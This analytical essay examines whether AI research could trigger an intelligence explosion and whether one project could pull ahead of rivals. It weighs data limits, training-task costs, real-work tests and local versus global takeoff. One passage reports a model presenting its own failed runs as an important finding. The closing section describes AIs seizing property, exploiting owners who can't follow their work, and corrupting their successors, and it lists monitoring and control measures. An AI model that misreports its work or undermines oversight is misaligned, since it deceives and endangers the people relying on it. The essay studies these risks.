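For most jobs, AI companies have little to train their models on. Programming is an exception, because people have put an enormous number of programs online, and those programs are examples of the work itself. The internet also has plenty of writing about raising money or winning elections, but most of it is description and advice. Reed compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Anthropic's Claude, for example, writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but is not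 great at playing it. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to program as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labor, and he thinks most other jobs are in the position programming would have been in then.

Reed argues that better sample efficiency would not help, because a learner that needs a tenth as many examples still can't learn from none. This claim is stronger than the theoretical limits on learning from data imply, since they allow a good reasoner to learn a lot from a little. But a learner rarely starts with no relevant data. A nurse who moves to a new hospital has no experience of that hospital and is useful within days, because most of what nurses know applies in any hospital. How much relevant data an AI has for a new job depends on how much transfers from its old ones, so Reed's argument here already assumes that little carries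 over.

AI companies could also try to simulate the missing experience. Reed answers that the automated researchers could not tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. A test of skill at becoming president would measure only what its designers thought to include. Even in programming, he reports, the people who maintain real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing bugs. Simulation works when someone understands a field well enough to write down its rules. Pilots learn a lot in flight simulators because engineers know how airplanes respond to the controls.

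Reed also considers an AI that knows little about the world when it leaves the data center but can learn any job very quickly. He doubts that researchers could develop such an AI without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems too pessimistic, because they could train an AI on some kinds of problems and measure how fast it learns others, using games, software, mathematics and records of past events. These problems would leave out much of human life, but they would let researchers compare learning methods.

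Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning before each game, and his plans fail within minutes. This is good evidence that planning is no substitute for playing. It does not show how many games a much better learner would need, which determines whether practice would delay an AI by days or decades.

### Knowledge that only a market reveals

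Reed's most ambitious claim is that even a perfect simulator could not supply the data for some tasks, because the data do not exist yet. He calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though in a footnote he credits Ludwig von Mises with making it first, in an essay on why socialist planners could not calculate sensibly without markets.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued that no single mind has all the facts relevant to running an economy. If one did, the problem would be one of pure logic. Instead, millions of people each know a few of the facts, for example that a machine is standing idle or a ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on facts they have never heard of. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

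The essay suits Reed because it separates intelligence from information. A cleverer planner still wouldn't know about the idle machine. However, the facts Hayek describes already exist in somebody's head, and an AI could collect many of them by reading prices and sales records or by asking people. Reed needs the stronger claim that some facts come into being only when someone offers a product and others decide whether to buy it. Hayek came closer to this in a 1968 lecture that described competition as a way of discovering facts nobody would otherwise know.

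In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November 2026, to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, wrote the first issues, and drew up a marketing plan and prices. All of that could happen in a data center, but the model couldn't learn there whether salespeople would pay for the newsletter, because they may not know themselves until they see it.

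Hayek's point applies to fewer fields than Reed's conclusion does. Managing a company depends heavily on what customers want, but curing Alzheimer's disease depends on how brain cells behave, and designing a tiny drone depends on aerodynamics and batteries. The last two require experiments, which may be slow, but researchers can discover the facts they need without a market.

If practice in the real world is necessary, an AI could still get a great deal of it. Dwarkesh Patel, who worked on the training data study described earlier, has written about a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in which copies of an AI take jobs all over the economy, learn from them as people do, and bring what they learn back to one shared model. If 100,000 copies worked for a day, the model would gain 400 years of experience, at 250 working days a year. But pooling experience would not speed up a task that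 takes a year to show results, and companies would have to find a good way to combine what the copies had learned.

Reed cites Patel in support, since both think AI has to work in the real world to improve. But Reed expects a laborious, expensive process in which AI companies may have to enter one industry after another. If Patel is right, the process could instead accelerate, because a more capable AI gets more jobs and so more experience. That would resemble the outcome Yudkowsky called combustion, with the whole economy contributing to AI progress.

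### Narrow and broad capabilities in the growth model

Cunningham and colleagues include a similar possibility in their model of AI progress. They divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which produce things of value in the economy. Better algorithms improve the narrow capabilities, which help find still better algorithms. This loop can accelerate without broad capabilities contributing to it, so AI research could speed up enormously with little effect on the economy.

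Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they improve when algorithms do. Suppose that when algorithms become 1% more efficient, broad capabilities rise by 0.5%. This pass-through of 0.5 is an elasticity. If it stays at 0.5, broad capabilities grow at half the percentage rate of algorithmic efficiency, and accelerate when it does. But the pass-through may shrink as algorithms improve, so Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition, called a superelasticity, that measures how fast the pass-through changes. The term is zero if the pass-through stays the same and negative if it shrinks.

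The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Algorithmic efficiency grows 10% a month at first, and the narrow loop is strong enough to double that growth rate each time efficiency quadruples. The pass-through starts at 0.5.

| Change in pass-through at each doubling of efficiency | Monthly growth of broad capabilities at the start | After two doublings | After four doublings | Largest possible total gain |
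|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 10% | 20% | unlimited |
| falls by 20% | 5% | 6.4% | 8.2% | 4.7-fold |
| falls by 40% | 5% | 3.6% | 2.6% | about twofold |

When the pass-through falls by 40% at each doubling, it shrinks faster than algorithmic progress speeds up, so broad capabilities grow ever more slowly. When it falls by 20%, broad capabilities accelerate, but each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds less than the last, so their total gain could never exceed 4.7-fold, even if algorithms became infinitely efficient. Growth could therefore meet the condition by speeding up briefly, then level off after a modest gain.

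Cunningham and colleagues guess that the extra term is close to zero because test scores have risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of training computation. But those scores measure AI's capabilities as a whole, so the guess does not cover broad capabilities separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the term could be negative for broad capabilities if larger training runs let AI surpass people at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds it back in other fields. This is Reed's claim in the model's terms, and nobody has measured it.

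They also call the division into two kinds of capability a strong simplification. Progress might accelerate wherever answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, and might later spread to work that is harder to check.

### What it costs to teach a skill

AI labs now teach models many skills with practice tasks called reinforcement learning environments. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. One environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. Another might be a spreadsheet program where it has to summarize a company's revenue by region.

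Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry. A model learns nothing from a task if it always fails or always succeeds, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time to begin with. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might discard the task. A model therefore needs harder tasks as it improves.

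Making these tasks takes skilled labor. Mechanize, a company of about 35 people that builds programming tasks for AI laboratories, says a typical task takes one engineer about a week. The engineer has to find something that leading models cannot do, write a grader, and study many failed attempts to make sure the failures come from the model and not the task. Checking the grader takes the most time. An early version may reject a good solution because it uses a different name for something.

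Reed takes this as evidence that companies are building superintelligence "one patch at a time". He describes each environment as a week's work, but Mechanize's figure of a week is for a single task. The difference matters little in programming, where an environment often contains only one task. But a copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, so the cost of building it is spread over all of them.

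According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex ones cost $20,000. Copying a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the workplace messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks.

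Companies also pay experts to write examples and grade models' answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) reports that Mercor, which hires such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of this came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid around two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms.

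Patel infers that training on a few skills doesn't improve all the others, since companies would otherwise seem to have little reason to buy so many separate tasks. The inference has some merit, but companies spend little on these tasks compared with what they spend on computing. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion. A company that expected its models to learn office work eventually might still pay a twentieth of that to have them learn it now, when customers want it. The spending shows that targeted practice is worth buying, which would be true even if a good deal of skill carried over to other work.

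Companies that sell AI training material expect demand for it to grow, and they would profit if it did. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a shortage of realistic environments will severely limit reinforcement learning. In PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Mercor's chief executive says that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable.

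An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI cuts the cost of producing this material faster than better models increase the need for it. Mechanize's engineers already direct AI agents instead of writing most of the code themselves, and the company has automated part of the work of making tasks. But it advises new staff to make their first idea for a task ten times harder, and it expects future tasks to need whole teams. These two trends have opposite effects, as in the model of costly details, and there are no published figures on which is stronger.

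OpenAI's measurements suggest that AI is not yet good at building environments to train and test models. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run. A Russian news article on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts their success rate at building environments at 29%. It also reports OpenAI's warning that the figures depend on which tasks its staff give the agents. Still, if AI could build good environments for other fields by itself, success at AI research would start to carry over to those fields, even if AI needed separate practice in each one.

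### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

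The models did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that needs judgment. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 put so much into a graphic that it was hard to read, although Epoch had provided many examples of its style.

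*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

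Two models with nearly the same test scores can therefore differ greatly at real work, as Reed would expect. But the failure on every task is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. If an evaluator drops the tasks that AI can do, AI will always fail the ones that are left. The average score is a better guide, and if the two rounds are comparable, it rose from 65% to 82% for Anthropic's best model in less than a month. Epoch's business is studying AI, so its tasks are partly AI research and provide little evidence about distant fields.

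Much of AI research is itself hard to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they left more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have favored their own approach. But if agents can't yet do this kind of research, we don't yet know whether an AI that could do it would also be good at other work that calls for judgment.

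The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers a wider range of work. Its Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects when the index first came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. AI is therefore improving at work far from AI research. But the index doesn't show how much of the improvement came from skills that carried over from other work and how much from skills that laboratories taught directly, and the newer models also used better supporting software.

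Even within one field, a large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain in output. As MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. The coding and release figures would make sense if writing code were a bit more than a third of the work of releasing software and AI did not speed up the rest, which includes deciding what to build and testing whether it works. The lack of a matching rise in downloads fits Hayek's point better, since people have to want the software.

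This result is about bottlenecks in production, and AI may have been able to do some of the work that nobody gave it. The same caution applies to a 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. For most of that time the models were much weaker than today's, and firms take a while to change how they work. Low economic impact is therefore only weak evidence that AI's abilities are narrow.

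### Mathematics, codes and robots

AI's most striking results of 2026 came in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified the proof a day after its release.

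These results show that AI can do things people haven't specifically prepared it to do. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 math problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Engineers could not have built a practice task for each problem, because nobody knew the answers. Practice on solved problems evidently carried over to unsolved ones, including some of the hardest in the field.

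But mathematics is poor evidence that skill carries over between fields. The answer to a mathematical question follows from definitions and axioms the model already has, so the model needs no new data. A computer can also check proofs, so developers don't have to pay people to grade the model's practice. Barber and Denain report that mathematics and programming were the original subjects of reinforcement learning environments. Mathematics therefore belongs with the easily checked work in which Cunningham and colleagues thought a narrow acceleration might occur, and Reed's argument is compatible with every one of these proofs. One founder told Barber and Denain that skill from mathematics tasks transfers less well than skill from some other tasks, though this is one person's impression.

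Cryptography, one of Hanson's examples of irreducible detail, shares these features. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), in The Record, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid and said it concerns algorithms now in use.

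Hanson thought people were usually right to expect that their codes would cost too much to break, but for these codes they overestimated how hard it would be to find a weakness. The announcement doesn't contradict his doubt that one general method could break every code, because the newer standards remain unbroken. But the cost of learning the specific facts a codebreaker needs seems to have fallen, since general-purpose AI companies found weaknesses that codebreaking specialists had missed.

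The example therefore supports a modest version of Hanson's view. The detail is real, but enough thinking could supply it, because the designs of widely used codes are public and an AI needs no new data to look for a flaw in them. By contrast, nobody can find the idle machine in Hayek's essay by thinking harder.

The announcement also weakens Reed's suggestion that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do with their models internally. Models that the companies had not released found weaknesses in systems that protect people everywhere, and both companies have moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. An AI's progress inside a laboratory can therefore matter outside it even if the AI is not good at everything.

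Robots offer a better test, because controlling a body is very different from writing proofs or code. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot, against 27.6% for its predecessor. Though it is a general system, it also did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots, which goes against the idea that a mind is a collection of separately developed modules.

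Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's statement that the model improved even at robotics tasks on which it had "never explicitly been trained". This is the most direct evidence so far that skill carries over, but it is ambiguous because the model may have practiced similar tasks or other kinds of robot control. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the RoboDojo score rose by 37 points, while the score on a difficult programming test rose by 14. Points on different tests are not comparable, but such a large jump in robotics would be easier to explain if Anthropic had added some robot training. Both robot tests also ran in simulation, which works well for robotics because engineers can write down the laws of motion, but they cannot do the same for what customers or voters will want.

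### Gains without added data

Public evidence doesn't settle whether skill at AI research carries over to other work, because laboratories do not say what they trained their models on. When a model gets better at architecture, outsiders can't tell whether its skill at programming carried over or whether the company bought thousands of architecture tasks to train it on.

A laboratory could test whether skill at AI research carries over by training two copies of a model that differ only in how much they practice AI research and programming. Neither copy would practice fields such as architecture or hospital scheduling, though both would have read about them. Suppose the extra practice halved the failure rate on programming tasks. Reed would be largely wrong if it also cut the failure rate in the unpracticed fields by 40%, since most of the gain would have carried over, and largely right if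 it cut that rate by only 2%.

The grading would have to come from people who do the work or from real results, because an automatic grader would bring back the problem in Reed's title. The experiment would also need repeating with each generation of models, because one comparison measures only the current pass-through from narrow to broad capabilities. The extra term in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is about how that pass-through changes as algorithms improve.

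Researchers should also measure how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar job by doing it. An AI might begin no better than its predecessor but reach a professional standard after a hundred attempts instead of ten thousand. First-attempt scores would not show this. If the number of attempts kept falling with each generation, practice would still be necessary, as Reed says, but it would be less and less of an obstacle.

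## Could one project pull far ahead of everyone else?

If AI research speeds itself up, it could do so in all leading laboratories at about the same time. Hanson argues that costly details limit the returns to intelligence, so no small project can outgrow the rest of the world. But this conclusion holds only if innovations also spread, or their owners sell them, faster than they build on one another within a single project.

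### Why costly detail is not enough

In the simple model of costly details, intelligence requires the same number of details whether or not projects share their discoveries, but sharing affects who gets ahead. In the model's explosive case, a project with a budget of 1 reaches infinite intelligence after 2 units of time, while a project with a budget of 1,000 takes 0.002 units. If a thousand projects with budgets of 1 pool their discoveries without waste, another project of that size working alone cannot keep up. If they all keep their discoveries secret, a project with a slight head start leaves the others behind.

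In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson rejects a scenario in which a small team and its AI become better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing, and take over within days or months. He compares this to a comic book in which a villain invents superweapons in a hidden laboratory. He asks what would let one project innovate faster than everyone else together, since the others are trying just as hard and would also benefit if better software makes it easier to write better software. Even with high returns to intelligence, the project would therefore need an advantage that the others lack and can't soon acquire.

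In 2013, Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge compounds, the nation with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year, and Australia's by 3%. China could grow quickly by importing knowledge that other countries had already produced. But hominids did leave chimpanzees behind, because the genes that improved hominid brains never reached the chimpanzees.

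### Local and global takeoff

Yudkowsky used these ideas to describe two extreme forms of an intelligence explosion.

| | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | A few | Very many |
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements cheaply | Similar enough to trade skills and code |
| Discoveries | Projects keep them secret | Projects mostly sell or publish them |
| Main source of an AI's progress | Its own work on itself | The whole economy of AIs and researchers |
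| Very large AIs | Act as a single agent | Split into parts with separate goals |
| Projects that fall behind | Fall further behind | Catch up by acquiring existing knowledge |
| Result | One AI can restrain or shut down its rivals | Much trade and no central control |

In the global case, AI projects sell their innovations because they gain more by selling them than by keeping them, like a novelist who sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers. In the local case, the leader's abilities rise so steeply near the end that a rival only seven days behind can no longer compete.

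The rows of the table need not go together, but Yudkowsky argues that high enough returns would produce a single winner almost regardless of the other rows. His example, which he considers too extreme to be plausible, is a trick that brings superintelligence and molecular manufacturing five seconds after someone finds it. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the winner has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, when waiting a few seconds would bring far more. The one exception he allows is that very large minds might inevitably break up into quarreling parts.

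Yudkowsky expected something closer to a local takeoff, in which one project pulls far ahead, mainly because he expected high returns to intelligence. But he respected Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike, and he noticed that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code. By 2013 he no longer found a global takeoff, in which many projects advance together, completely unthinkable.

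The five-second example works because the rival's delay is long compared with the time the leader needs to improve. In the earlier example of two projects with r = 1.5, the rival always reaches each level 0.11 units of time after the leader, but the leader achieves more and more within that delay. The same happens if capability, on some agreed scale, doubles at different speeds.

| Capability doubles every | Lead over a rival 90 days behind | Lead over a rival 7 days behind |
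|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 1.02-fold |
| 24 days | 13-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 7 days | 7,400-fold | twofold |

Copying has to speed up along with research to prevent a single winner. The rivals' own AIs could do some of the copying, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company which knows exactly how a new model works still has to train its own, which might take three months. Training time limits the leader too. If the leader doubled its capability every week, the gains would have to come from changes that take less than a week to put in place. A rival that knew about those changes could adopt them just as quickly, so the outcome would depend on whether it found out about them.

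### Building improvements or buying them

An AI might also improve faster by trading than by working on itself. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, points out that the usual argument for a single winner works only if self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI. An AI that improves faster by earning money and buying what it needs will progress at the pace of the economy it trades with. If developers also license their algorithms to each other, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable.

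In Hoffman's model, intelligence depends on S^α H^β, where S is software that the AI is best placed to write itself and H is hardware it has to buy. The exponents α and β measure how much each contributes. The AI divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware. To become intelligent as fast as possible, it should spend a share α/(α + β) of its effort on software, even if hardware gets cheaper. This share is one half if the two contribute equally, and three quarters if α is three times β.

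Trade doesn't rule out an explosion, since the AI's intelligence still explodes if the exponents add up to more than 1, but it ties part of the AI's growth to other people's work. If software matters most and the AI keeps its improvements private, Hoffman thinks the process begins to resemble the one Yudkowsky feared. He also considers a project that borrows money for hardware so that its AI can work only on its own software.

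AI companies today raise money from both investors, who pay for many of their chips, and customers, who pay to use their models. But selling access also helps rivals catch up. A competitor can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. A company that kept its best model to itself would leak less knowledge to rivals but give up the revenue from selling access.

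### How far behind the followers are

One public measure of how fast others catch up is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

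This delay has not grown steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. If open developers had made every discovery themselves at half the leaders' speed, they would have fallen another year behind over those two years. They work with far smaller budgets, so the fairly stable delay suggests they get many of their improvements from the leaders.

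Other measures put the delay higher. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists a delay of six to seven months in hacking ability that October. *How far behind are open models?* finds a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. *What comes next with open models* says the gap has always been six to 18 months.

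The gap also depends on the task. In a table published in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on a test of computer tasks, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scores 39.4%, against 65.8% for GPT-6 Astra. An average over many tests can make a follower look closer than it is at the hardest work, which probably matters most for AI research.

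The leading AI company changes often. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led its capability index for about a year after the model's release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a summary by the bank MUFG of rankings based on users' votes, reports that the order has changed dozens of times in three years and that the difference between first and tenth place is often not statistically significant. Voters may not notice differences that matter in research, but on both measures no company has kept a long public lead since GPT-4.

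Ideas reach competitors when researchers talk to one another or change jobs, and when a successful product shows that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After o1 showed that a model could improve its answers by reasoning at length, several companies built similar models within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes how an open model matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by December of that year.

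Distillation bears most directly on Hanson's argument, because the follower acquires details without having to discover them. Only about 4 billion tokens are needed to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to a smaller model, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. But a small model loses much of the original's ability. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A follower also has to run its own training by trial and error to match the leaders across many kinds of work.

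For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Leaders can copy too, especially from open models, and some innovations, such as the Transformer, help leaders more than followers. So the spread of innovations can keep followers within a few months of the leaders without ever allowing them to catch up.

### The same result from two laboratories

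On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs show that computing a quantity called the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers takes more than any polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The minimum number of operations in Anthropic's proof grows like the exponential of (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's grows slightly more slowly, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

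张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The differences suggest that OpenAI did not simply rework Anthropic's paper. OpenAI may well have already had its proof and published it on seeing Anthropic's, in which case the two discoveries could have been weeks apart. Even so, both companies were able to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for almost half a century.

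The cryptographic weaknesses that the two companies found separately are a similar case, although the companies did not say in their joint statement who was first or whether they found the same weaknesses. Keeping methods secret does not stop another capable company from making the same discovery.

This makes it harder to believe that either company has a secret insight far beyond the other's. It is much weaker evidence that knowledge spreads widely. The two companies hire from the same group of researchers and train models on the same published mathematics, so they could reach the same result while everyone else remains behind.

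### Private models and very large budgets

Delays measured on public models can also be shorter than the real ones. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof came from an internal research version of Claude, and both companies found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 four months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was actually about seven months behind in December. The followers have unreleased models too, but outsiders can't tell how good anyone's are. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, it would appear to make no progress even as its lead grew.

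Hanson's argument is also about a small project, but the leading laboratories are no longer small. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent more than Anthropic. The leaders will soon have data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Few organizations can afford that, so frontier AI already has one feature of Yudkowsky's local extreme, a small number of leading projects.

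A project with only a few competitors needs a much smaller advantage to match them all than one with many. A project that does a thousandth of the world's AI research would have to become 999 times as productive to match everyone else combined. If five equal laboratories did all the research, one would need to become only four times as productive while the others stayed the same. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, but that estimate is probably too high, and the other laboratories also have AI assistants.

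Epoch AI thinks AI assistants could still widen the gap, because a company with more chips can run more copies of the best models to do research. In April 2026 it judged the effect noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, a tenfold difference in computing power could produce a growing difference in capability, even if followers buy chips as fast as leaders do.

Hanson's question now has a more plausible answer than it had in 2014. A project might outpace the others because of more chips, better AI researchers and unreleased models, even without a general theory of intelligence. At first, though, it would be ahead of only a handful of other AI companies. To overtake the rest of the world combined, it would also need abilities that carry over to manufacturing, politics or war, where other people hold most of the resources and much of the knowledge.

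### What follows for catastrophic risk

Costly details and the fast spread of ideas make it less likely that an AI from a small laboratory could suddenly take over the world. AI could still be dangerous, because many of the ways it could cause a catastrophe don't require one project to be far ahead.

Hanson puts the probability of foom far below 1%. He expects many companies to supply competing AIs under ordinary law, with rapid but mostly gradual change. But he considers several other fears reasonable. AI might take over most work quite suddenly. People who own neither AIs nor the chips, energy and land that AIs need would then lose most of their wealth, and most of humanity might starve without enough charity. Hanson recommends insurance that would pay people from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI took most jobs.

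He also takes seriously the possibility that a coalition of AIs and human allies could seize other people's property, which might leave most humans dead. Less dramatically, AIs could take advantage of owners who can't follow their work, as managers sometimes do. An AI economy might also grow so fast that people would live through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years.

Hanson thinks punishment, social disapproval and attackers' fear of becoming the next victims mostly prevent violent seizures today. If AIs came to do most of the policing and fighting, these deterrents would protect people only as long as enough AIs went on enforcing the rules that protect human property. Hanson also expects companies to test their AIs carefully because they pay for most mistakes themselves. He suggests stricter liability and compulsory insurance where mistakes would mainly harm outsiders.

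A global takeoff could leave humans behind even without violence. AIs could trade better ways of thinking among themselves, but nobody could install these in a human brain. Yudkowsky compares humans in this situation to the inhabitants of a closed country where investment is difficult. Someone who cared about them could find a way to help, but other investments would earn more. He thinks a global takeoff is better than a local one in one respect, because having some AIs that care about people would do some good, whereas in a local takeoff everything depends on the winner.

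The spread of innovations also spreads dangerous abilities. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model several months behind the leaders at hacking, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. If competitors catch up within months, a monopoly is less likely, but defenders have only those months to prepare.

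Faster AI research would leave even less time. Ord worries that it would speed up capabilities more than the work that makes them safe, such as safety research, careful decisions inside companies and society's efforts to adapt. Each new model would be a larger step beyond the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately dangerous systems. An AI with harmful goals that helped build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them.

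All of these dangers could arise without an explosion in the strict sense. If research went ten times as fast, a rival three months behind would lack two and a half years of progress at the old pace, so a single winner would also become more likely. Ord's possible responses include close monitoring, human control, monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses and bans on some methods.

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Yudkowsky pointed out that a project which checks every change its AI makes to itself will be slower than a less careful one, so it needs a large enough advantage in funding, computing or researchers to make up for the delay. A company with a three-month lead can spend at most three months on extra checks before someone else overtakes it.

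If Reed is right that AI has to work in the real economy to gain broad abilities, policymakers should watch deployment as well as laboratories. Reed thinks the owners of data about that work have more power than they realize, and he suggests they use it, as he says Ukraine is doing. He suggests that Europe, too, has valuable data from its long experience in science and industry. AI companies might also enter industries one at a time, running the businesses themselves to learn from them.

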